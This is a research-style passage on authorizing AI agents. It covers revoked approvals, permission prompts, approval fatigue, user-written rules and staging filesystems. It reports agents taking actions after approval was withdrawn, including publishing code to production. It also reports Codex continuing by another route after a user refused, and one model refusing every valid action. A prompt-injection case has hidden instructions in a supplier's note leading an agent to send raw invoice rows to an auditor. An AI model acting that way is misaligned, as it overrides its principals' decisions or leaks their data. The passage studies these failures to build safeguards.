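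In the other five, the approval still applied after something had changed. One OpenClaw flaw let an approved script run after someone had rewritten it. Another let a queued action run after the policy had become stricter.

The 17 advisories show that looking only for changes after approval would miss many real flaws. The vendors had labelled four of the five stale approvals, but none of the 12 mismatches, as time-of-check to time-of-use problems. This split doesn't show how common each failure is across agents, because 13 of the advisories concern OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro did the classification himself.

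Two widely used agent frameworks, LangChain and OpenHands, also run an approved call without checking the approval again. An agent can invalidate one of its own approvals by acting on another. In one LangChain test, all five models put two changes to a ticket in a single message, and both changes were approved for version 7 of the ticket. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second approval no longer applied. LangChain made the second change anyway in all five cases.

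### Whether the agent notices

Santos-Grueiro tested whether models would notice that an approval had lapsed and stop by themselves. The test gave five models 18 tasks that involved changing small local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a status tool it could consult.

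The table counts the runs in which an agent completed the task with an action that was no longer authorised. Each model had 36 runs per signal, but Claude Fable 5's figures cover only the runs it answered, because its provider refused many of the requests.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
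| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The first column makes the models look more careless than they were. In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change, so completing the task was bound to be unauthorised. In the other 14, rereading the record would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still completed the task in eight of those runs and Gemma in 13.

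A notice helped much more reliably than a status tool. GPT-5.6 Sol consulted the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs and almost stopped making unauthorised changes, but Sonnet consulted it in only 12. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the notice came too late because the model had sent its preparation and the final change together.

Even an attentive model will miss a withdrawal that comes after its last check. Caution alone doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, each model received confirmation of whether the approval was still valid and had to commit or abort. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead with only four of 215 invalid actions, but it also refused all 54 valid ones on the grounds that it needed to check again, which the test didn't allow.

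### Publishing code after a withdrawal

In the coding tasks, each model fixed two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then tested the code, committed it and tried to publish it to production. In some runs, the owner silently withdrew production approval after the agent had read it. Santos-Grueiro compared a release service that checked only the state of the code with one that also checked the approval when publishing.

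After approval was withdrawn, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet made 12 attempts to publish to production through the unprotected service. All 12 succeeded, and all the published code passed its tests. The protected service published none of the 12 changes whose approval had been withdrawn and all 12 that were still approved. After a refusal, the agents published to a separately approved staging area in 11 runs and stopped in one. The release instructions had named staging as the fallback, so this doesn't show that agents can find a fallback on their own.

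The 12-to-none result was almost guaranteed because the unprotected service did not check approvals. The more informative finding is that none of the three models checked the approval's status before first trying to publish, although the instructions named a command for doing so. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, even with a valid approval, so their runs provide little evidence about how they handle withdrawn approvals.

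Ordinary success scores can miss this failure. Santos-Grueiro added revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an established test of agents, and withdrew that permission just before the first change. Without protection, the four models other than Qwen made the change in all 12 of their runs. The official scorer gave every run full credit because it checked only the final database.

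### Costs and assumptions

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's checker, took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to admit an action than a simpler checker enforcing the same policy. The complete path through both services took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures don't measure the delay from adding a check where there was none before, but delays this small hardly matter for an email.

Refused work can be a bigger problem. When 16 requests tried to change the same record at once, each with an approval for the record's current version, the first changed the version and the other 15 failed. In the LangChain tests, the policy tied approval to the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read caused three or four refusals per model. Tying approval only to the fields that matter would avoid those refusals, but the policy's writer must know which fields those are.

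The safety guarantee depends mainly on the policy declaring every relevant fact and on every protected action passing through the check. If nobody lists Alice's employment as a premise, the system will allow the report to go to her after she has left the firm, as the policy permits. If the agent can also send mail through a command line with another token, that mail bypasses the check. The parties that sign claims must also do so honestly and give each justification a unique identifier.

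Santos-Grueiro had a computer check the proofs, but they apply to a mathematical model, not to the Python services that ran the experiments. In most protected runs, the service and the experiment's scorer applied the same rule. The absence of unauthorised actions shows that the service enforced the declared policy, but not that the policy matches what the owner wants.

### One purchase, two agents

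An approval can also stop covering an action because an agent has already used it. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates the job to two sub-agents, allowing each to buy one. Each sub-agent stays within its own limit, but together they buy two items.

Park and Sandhu's model can express the shared limit because an attribute may change as a result of access. Their example is prepaid credit:

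$$\mathrm{allowed}(s,o,r) \Rightarrow \mathrm{credit}(s) \geq \mathrm{value}(o,r)$$

$$\mathrm{credit}(s) := \mathrm{credit}(s) - \mathrm{value}(o,r)$$

If a task has a credit of one and an item costs one, the first purchase uses up the credit. But two sub-agents could both read the credit before either purchase reduces it, which is another gap between check and use. Park and Sandhu leave it to whoever implements the model to prevent this. Zhou and Zhang check the remaining allowance and reserve it in one indivisible step, so once one sub-agent has reserved it, none is left for the other.

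Even a single agent can exceed the limit by retrying. If the connection times out after a shop has accepted an order and the agent orders again, it has bought twice. Many services guard against this by accepting an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so that they can recognise a repeat. This works for ordinary software, which resends the same request. But after a timeout an AI agent may change the order, split it in two or switch to another shop, and the new request may no longer carry the old identifier.

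For this reason, Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the allowance reserved until the outcome is known. Under AP2's rule on repeat purchases, the agent also has to wait, because a timeout is not a rejection. If the shop never answers, the task can stay blocked indefinitely, even if the purchase never went through. But releasing the allowance too soon risks a second purchase, so the best solution is a service that can report what happened to the first order.

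### What a withdrawal can still stop

The effect of withdrawing permission depends on how far the action has gone. If the agent hasn't read the records yet, the worker can prevent it from reading them by removing its access. Once the agent has copied them into a draft, removing access stops only further reading, so she needs a separate restriction on what it does with the copy.

If approval for an email is withdrawn before the harness submits it, a check just before submission can stop it. After that, only the mail service can stop it, for example by cancelling a scheduled delivery. If the service hasn't replied, withdrawing approval prevents another attempt, but it remains unclear whether the first succeeded. A shop can refund an unwanted purchase, but a report can't be recalled once it has been delivered.

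In the middle stage, people can easily think they have stopped an agent when they haven't. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has put a message in another service's queue and reserved something with a provider. The controller cancels the task, revokes its token and sees its process exit, but the queued message still exists, and a remote worker can use it to complete the reservation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of a related case in which sub-agents keep running after the agent that started them is shut down. It recommends passing the stop signal down to them and checking permission again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, delay or retry.

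Stopping every sub-agent can interrupt one that is also working for someone else under separate permission. Zhu and Wang's method lets that sub-agent continue only after it switches to acting solely on the other person's authority.

The method first retires the old grant so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service involved then installs a barrier that rejects further actions under that grant, and the service accounts for the actions it had already accepted. Finally, a coordinator matches the messages services sent one another, in case one was still in transit when both services looked idle. In small simulated tests, cancelling the task or retiring the grant without barriers let an already scheduled action through in all three runs. With barriers, the services rejected it in all four runs, including one after a restart. The tests used no outside providers, so they show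 that the barriers work as designed, but not how easily real services could install them.

Expiry is simpler because it needs no stop message, but it takes effect only after a delay. When the approval and the resource belong to different services, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation, a single-use permission for one exact action that expires after a set time. If the manager withdraws her approval after the service issues the reservation, the agent can still use the reservation until it expires. If the reservation lasts for τ and each clock may be wrong by up to ε, the action can happen up to τ + 2ε after the service issued it.

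A shorter reservation lifetime leaves less time for a late action but can block legitimate work. In a desktop test with 16 simultaneous requests for different records, almost none finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, but nearly 99% finished within a one-second reservation. The delay came mostly from the test program. When each request ran in its own process on cloud machines, about 96% finished within 100 milliseconds. A suitable lifetime therefore depends on the system. If a manager needs to withdraw her approval with immediate effect, the approval service must be able to revoke the reservation.

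*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests that reviewers ask whether revoking a task stops calls already pending or in flight, or only later ones. Some services can't provide the evidence to answer, in which case Zhu and Wang's method returns "indeterminate". It never treats a timeout as proof that the work has stopped. Similarly, if the mail service can't confirm whether it accepted the report, the worker should assume that Alice may already have it.

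## Consent and the moment at which a person is asked

A check at the commit point can confirm that the manager approved this exact email and has not withdrawn her approval, but not that she understood what she was approving. Her understanding depends on what the request showed her, when she received it and how many other requests she had already answered that day.

### What a valid yes requires

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and as easy to withdraw as to give. These rules govern organisations that process personal data, so a programmer who lets an agent run a command on her own computer is usually not giving consent in the legal sense. A worker also cannot consent for a client whose details appear in her report. But the five requirements are still a useful test for the most common request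 coding agents make, which is for permission to run a particular command.

*Freely given* means that the person can refuse without suffering for it. The prompt has a "No" button, and the worst result of pressing it is usually an unfinished task, which is much milder than the pressure an employer can put on an employee. But a refusal may not hold. A programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had turned down several requests from Codex. The prompt let the programmer refuse an action but not the purpose behind it, and Codex stopped asking and carried on by another route. The programmer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the earlier refusals.

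When a person chooses "Don't ask again" instead of approving a command once, their consent is often no longer specific. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex wrote a long shell script and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the user can. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules allowing whatever the agent ran through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. Such a rule is almost as broad as allowing every command, because a Python program can do nearly anything its user can.

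Permission prompts are weakest at ensuring that consent is informed, because a command's text often doesn't reveal its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine command that builds a program from its source code. If one of the program's outside components is malicious, the build can also read the user's login key and change her system's settings, yet the prompt shows only an ordinary build command. Expertise helps her little unless she opens every script the command will run.

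It is clear when a user has pressed "Yes", but less clear what she meant by it. Salerno and colleagues warn that a run of approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so software that learns a user's preferences from her past answers could treat fatigue as trust. In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and a user who has switched them off has expressed nothing about the specific command being run.

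Withdrawing permission is rarely as easy as giving it. Stopping a command doesn't restore the files it has already deleted, and a standing permission can be hard to take back, as with folder access in Claude Cowork.

When a person approves an agent's command once, their consent is usually specific and unambiguous but often uninformed. A better approval prompt could give them the missing information, but only if they read it.

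### What phones taught about timing

Phone makers faced this problem before agents existed. In 2012, Android phones listed an app's permissions at installation, and users could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether people read the list. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones, without revealing that they were security researchers.

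In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people who were observed and whose attention could be scored, four (17%) looked at the permissions list, ten (42%) didn't know it existed, and ten knew about it but ignored it. Three of those who ignored it said they used to read it.

Few people understood what they were accepting. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only eight of 302 (3%) got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of the answers contained at least one correct option. The design caused some of the confusion. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let the app charge their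 credit card, while 35% knew that it let the app place calls.

*How to Ask for Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes between reading a question and weighing the answer, and responding to a simple cue such as the position of the "OK" button. Repetition and interruption make people more likely to respond to the cue. Slides for the paper cite a 2010 experiment in which 95% of participants consented to fake Windows security prompts. The paper draws two design principles from this kind of evidence: ask for the user's attention only when the consequences are severe, and avoid interrupting her main task.

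They turned the principles into a procedure for choosing how a phone should grant each permission:

1. If the user can easily undo the action, or its abuse would merely annoy her, grant the permission automatically and keep a record of which app used it.
2. If the user starts the action herself or can alter it, build the permission into a control that the phone draws, such as a photo chooser or a "Send" button.
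3. If neither applies, interrupt her with a dialog when the app needs the permission.
4. If the app must be able to act when she can't answer, ask at installation.

Applied to 83 smartphone permissions, the procedure would grant 55% automatically, build 23% into controls, and request 16% through dialogs and 6% at installation. This exercise was done on paper and checked against 20 popular iPhone apps, but not tested with users.

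One of their examples closely resembles the manager's approval. When an iPhone app composed a text message, the phone showed it to the user as an editable preview and sent it only after she pressed "Send". A similar screen could show the manager the report, its attachments and Alice's address. The manager would then be checking a letter before it goes out, as part of her job, instead of interrupting her job to answer a security question.

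But the procedure suits agents less well than phone apps. Such controls work because the user usually starts the action, whereas an agent chooses most of its own steps. More of its actions would therefore require dialogs that interrupt the user, which Felt and colleagues wanted to keep rare.

People asked at installation also don't know the circumstances in which an app will use its permission. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified phones that recorded each use of a protected resource for a week. In one recorded case, the music app Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks while the phone's owner was playing Solitaire. The researchers then showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when apps used these resources and asked whether they would have allowed the access. At least 80% of participants would have blocked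 at least one request, and overall they wanted to block over a third of the requests. Their answers depended mainly on how private they considered the data and whether they could see why the app needed it.

From version 6 in 2015, Android instead asked for sensitive permissions when an app first needed them, as iPhones already did for some data. The user could then see what the app was doing before she answered. But her answer also applies to later requests, in contexts she may never have considered. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposes a model that infers when the context has changed, so that the phone asks again only then.

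People respond to context when a phone asks for permission at the time of use. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 Android users in ten countries and regions for 30 days on their own phones and recorded about 36,000 permission decisions. Participants were more than twice as likely to deny a request they hadn't expected. They denied 15.4% of requests when the app gave no explanation and 7.1% when it gave one.

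Cao and colleagues measured whether people agreed to requests, not whether they were right to agree, so their results don't show that every request should include an explanation. They also cite earlier work which found that many apps' explanations were wrong. An agent's explanation has the same weakness if the model that proposes an action also writes the reason for it. A description drawn from a record of what the agent has done would be safer for the user.

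### One dangerous command among many safe ones

A developer using Claude Code can have to answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, far more than a phone owner did. Anthropic published an experiment on the effect of so many prompts in August 2026, when it announced that automated review would become Claude Code's default on most of its paid plans. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Approving the command ran nothing harmful.

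The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the reviewer had allowed, so having a person check everything it let through would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This approval fatigue explains only a small part of the low detection rate. If the testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so shorter sessions or fewer prompts would not have been enough.

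Developers may do better at work than these testers did. The testers were in a workspace built for the study, so approving a bad command could not harm their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful or more eager to finish. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study measures how often a group misses a single surprise, not how one person performs over months. Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned the position of the dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers were still working after 50 prompts.

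Anthropic also makes the reviewer that won the comparison. The published results don't show how many harmless commands either side refused, and a reviewer can raise its detection rate by blocking more of everything. These problems could not easily account for the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but an independent study on developers' own projects might find a smaller one. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

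Its users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which supports the experiment's finding, though less clearly. The high approval rate for prompts doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a plan because they want a better one, not only because they see a danger. Still, the contrast shows that the same people will say no when asked about what they want done.

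### What programmers report doing

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 programmers between June and August 2026 about how they handle permission prompts, then surveyed 115 to see whether the patterns held more widely. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

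Nearly half of the survey respondents said they read carefully, which is hard to reconcile with testers missing six in seven dangerous commands. The two groups and settings differ, and people who volunteer for a survey about permissions may care about them more than most. But the figures from Salerno and colleagues are self-reported, and a third of respondents admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with a three-hour deadline described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it if it worked.

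Respondents pay more attention to riskier requests. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected, which matches the behaviour of Android users. Almost all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds of access, while 56% would never grant an agent full administrative control of the machine. One programmer who was interviewed was cautious about deletions and relied on backups and version history to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest that prompts say whether the user can undo an action and how.

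Many programmers already do much of their checking outside the prompt. Half of the respondents set limits before the agent starts, 69% interrupt or redirect it while it works, and 52% check the result at the end.

### Before, during or after the work

When a person reviews a plan, they decide on many steps at once, and the plan describes those steps in terms of the user's goal. But a plan contains only what the agent expects to do. If it includes running a formatting script, and the script unexpectedly deletes the project's documentation as well, a person reading the plan would have had no reason to object.

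Asking the user about each action can catch a departure from the plan before it does harm, as long as the user can tell what the action will do and is still paying attention. It remains the only option for steps that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or disclosing a password.

If an agent asks for permission after doing the work but before it takes effect, the user can judge the work itself rather than a prediction of it. But an early mistake can spoil all the later work that depends on it. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Jieyu Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. The software must also be able to hold the work until the user approves it, which is easy for a draft email but harder for edits to hundreds of files.

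### Holding back changes to files

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes back until the user accepts them. They first collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 involved actual harm, and the rest covered demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without asking for approval, and in 31, some of them among the 80, the prompt had not shown what the command would do. Failures of the model contributed to 168 reports and failures of the harness to 218, so poor review was seldom the whole explanation. The reports show how things go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people rarely file a report when an agent works as intended.

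YoloFS sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the changed version and carries on working. At the end, the user sees a list of the files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed. She can then commit the changes to disk, which the agent can't do itself, or discard them.

After each command, YoloFS also takes a snapshot and shows the agent what the command changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. Returning to an earlier state can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS pauses any access to a sensitive location and asks the user first. It asks about the file, such as her login key, regardless of which command is trying to read it. Her answer can apply once or become a rule for that file or folder, and she can change the rule at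 any time. If she doesn't respond in time, YoloFS denies the access.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. Codex asked in all 11, but its prompts showed the command without the hidden effect. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight tasks, without being told to look for it.

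In the other three, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to a deployment folder and then deleted the original, which Claude Code took for normal behaviour. The original was still safe on disk, and Zhong and colleagues count such cases as correctable by the user, but no user took part in the test. Someone reading the list would have to notice that the deleted folder mattered, after an agent had already judged the change reasonable. The projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so the lists were much shorter than they would be after a day's work on a real project.

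They then ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and its prompts to the user fell from an average of 0.9 per task to 0.4. Codex also averaged 0.4. A program answered the prompts and always allowed access, and the count excludes the review at the end. The test therefore shows that YoloFS interrupts the user less, but not that it saves her time overall or leads her to better decisions.

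Staging works only for effects that stay on the machine, so YoloFS could hold back the worker's report but not the email used to send it.

### Showing what an action would complete

When an action can't be undone, the prompt has to include the information the person needs to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines a case much like the worker's report. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step gives her no reason to refuse.

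The alternative screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. Text above the buttons states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that statement, but she must decide for herself whether the action breaks the restriction.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per version. Each participant judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions.

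| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

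Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment for differences between scenarios and participants, the consequence screen led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers did equally badly with both, with seven unsafe approvals out of 30 for each.

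The statements participants read were also known to be correct. In a separate test without people, the software that traces a file's origins identified 107 of 120 violations, so a real reviewer would sometimes see an incomplete account. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice when a confident summary is wrong.

Even with the most basic prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks differed, and so did the proportion of requests that were unsafe. People have much more reason to keep checking when every other request is unsafe than when a single unsafe request appears in a long session of harmless commands.

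The benefit of a better prompt also depends on how rare unsafe requests are. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and that the rates in the table still hold. Moving from the short description to the consequence screen would stop about three more unsafe actions, but reviewers would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and, at the median times, spend nearly five more hours reading. The change would be worthwhile if each of the three unsafe actions would have sent a client's records to the wrong firm, but not if the user could have undone them with a click.

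## Rules a user sets in advance

People who answer many permission prompts stop reading them, so one remedy is to let them answer once, before the agent starts. A standing rule is a recorded decision that the harness applies to every later action of a certain kind. The worker might allow her assistant to read the approved records at any time and forbid it from ever deleting email.

Products usually offer three settings for a given kind of action. "Allow" lets the actions run without a prompt and "never" blocks them, so with either one the user has decided in advance. With "ask", the user still has to decide each time a prompt appears.

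Rules can conflict. Suppose the worker forbids email to outside addresses and then adds a rule allowing email to Alice, who has an outside address. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code checks prohibitions first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and applies the first one that matches. Under that order, a narrow permission can't override a broad prohibition, so the agent couldn't email Alice until the worker rewrote the prohibition. This is inconvenient but cautious. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists the opposite result, in which an old "always allow" overrides a newer prohibition, as a fault to test for. It also warns that if a harness merges every rules file it finds, a code project written by someone else can include a file that grants the project permissions.

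Removing a rule can be harder than adding one. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system that turns a sentence, such as a request to open the July calendar, into a formal permission, which the user then reviews. If two permissions overlap and the user removes one, the other may still allow the same access, so she has to keep track of overlaps herself.

A standing rule replaces many decisions with one, and the user sets the limit herself when no half-finished task depends on her answer. The main objection is that she writes the rule with certain cases in mind and the harness applies it to others. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An agent looking for prices asks to search a sales folder, and the user, tired of prompts, chooses "Always allow" for the search tool. Later the agent uses the same tool to search her whole home directory, then emails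 out what it found with another tool she has allowed. The harness allows each call because she has already permitted the tool. Michael and Roesner make the same objection to two research systems that learn from a user's answers and in effect assume that a decision made once holds in all later circumstances.

### The rules developers write

Programmers often write very broad rules for themselves. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, and that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% had the interpreter rules described earlier, which permit nearly as much. If all three figures are shares of active users, only about 3% of those who had written a shell rule had kept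 to narrower ones.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had gone further than writing rules, by either using the mode that skips permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" on a shell command.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for automated review, and they don't show what the agents did with the access. Some of these users may run Claude Code on a disposable machine, where a broad rule poses little risk. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because the commands would otherwise skip the automated reviewer. The rule applies again when the user switches to another mode.

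### One simulated day, three designs

Yan tested standing rules on people without a software background. In early August 2026, 121 US residents supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, and 113 remained after Yan applied preset exclusion criteria. The assistant sorted an inbox and calendar, got the user to the airport and finished the trip plans. It proposed the same 18 actions to every participant. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions outside the task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

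One group of 34 people approved or denied each of 18 actions. A second group of 44 had automated review, in which a model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting eight through and passing ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The remaining 35 people wrote four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. These categories describe consequences because the technical names of an agent's tools mean little to most users. Five of the actions fell into none of the categories and ran automatically.

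| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the required actions under all three designs, so the other two designs did not block more overreach simply by blocking more actions of every kind.

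The rules themselves removed only about two of the seven prompts saved in the table. The other five came from actions that no category covered, so someone who chose "ask" for everything would have seen 13 prompts. The saving in total time, 13 seconds on average, was too small to distinguish from chance. Yan expects the saving to grow with use, since people write the rules only once.

### Why the rules stopped so little

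The 35 people wrote 140 rules, and 114 were "ask". Only the other 26 (10 "allow" and 16 "never") settled a decision in advance. Sixteen people chose "ask" in all four categories.

Each participant faced seven overreach actions, for a total of 245. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, so 148 overreach actions ran in all.

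Postponing the decision doesn't explain the result by itself, because the other two groups also decided on every overreach action at a prompt. The people who had written rules said yes more often, for each of the seven actions:

| Overreach action | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
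| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All prompts about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

If the rule-writers had approved prompts at the first group's rate of 40%, about 95 of their 245 overreach actions (39%) would have run, almost exactly the first group's result. The few rules that decided whether an action ran therefore did no harm overall, and the rule-writers did worse only because of how they answered prompts.

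Part of the gap arose because the people who still saw prompts were the more willing ones. Someone who wrote "never" for private data, for example, saw no prompt about her messages. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even if everyone whose rule had settled an action would have refused it at a prompt, the group's approval rate would have been 54% (133 out of 245), still well above 40%.

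Yan's data don't show what caused the rest. Fewer prompts alone can't explain it, since the automated-review group saw about as many as the rule-writers and approved 46%. The rule-writers don't seem to have rushed either, because they spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the first group. People may feel safer after setting rules and so look less critically at what gets past those rules, but nobody has tested that. Participants reported feeling equally in control under all three designs.

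Approving overreach was also not always a mistake. The label depends on whether the task called for an action, not on whether the person wanted it, and 88% of the first group was happy to have the assistant call the airport. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that permission systems keep what an agent may do separate from what the user has asked for. Other approvals are harder to explain as preferences. Before the simulated day, participants had said whether an assistant should do certain things without being asked. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" was later prompted to approve the same kind of action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

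### What the comparison leaves open

The three designs differed in when people decided, how much each decision covered, and who wrote the policy. The experiment didn't test these differences separately, so it can't show that writing one's own rules makes a person less careful.

The four categories were also very coarse, which partly explains why people chose "ask". "Spend money" covered both the ride the user had requested and insurance she hadn't. "Allow" would have permitted the insurance and "never" would have blocked the ride, so "ask" was sensible. But 23 of the 35 people also chose "ask" for private data, where "never" would have blocked nothing the user had requested. They couldn't have known when they wrote the rule that both private-data actions in the script would be overreach.

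Assignment to the groups was only partly random. The first round of recruitment left 16 people in the rules group, so Yan recruited more for that group alone. In the original random sample the rules did slightly worse, blocking 25 points less overreach than approval of each action. But if each design was equally likely, chance would rarely put only 16 of 94 people in one group. More people may have dropped out when they had to write rules, in which case those who stayed could differ from the others. Participants also had no real money or messages at risk.

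A real product would have to sort tools into these categories automatically, a step the study avoided by using fixed labels. Yan also built software that does this by using a language model to classify each tool from its description. In a simulation of "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11%. Because the software classifies tools by their general capabilities and doesn't use the details of a particular call, it can't distinguish a message to Alice from a message to Bob.

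### Reusing a decision within a boundary

Programmers who write rules often permit nearly everything, while most of the rules Yan's participants wrote did not determine any decision. Narrower rules might avoid both problems, but people need help writing them. Li and colleagues' system, ConLeash, proposes such rules when the agent makes a concrete request.

ConLeash sits between the agent and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. It describes each tool call by a boundary with four parts: where the data comes from (*l_i*), where it goes (*l_o*), whether it is sensitive (*τ*), and what the call does, such as read, write or delete (*E*). A new call with boundary *φ* runs without a prompt if it fits inside a boundary *φ′* that the user has already allowed:

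$$\varphi \sqsubseteq \varphi' \quad\text{exactly when}\quad x \sqsubseteq x' \ \text{ for every } x \in \{l_i,\ l_o,\ \tau,\ E\}$$

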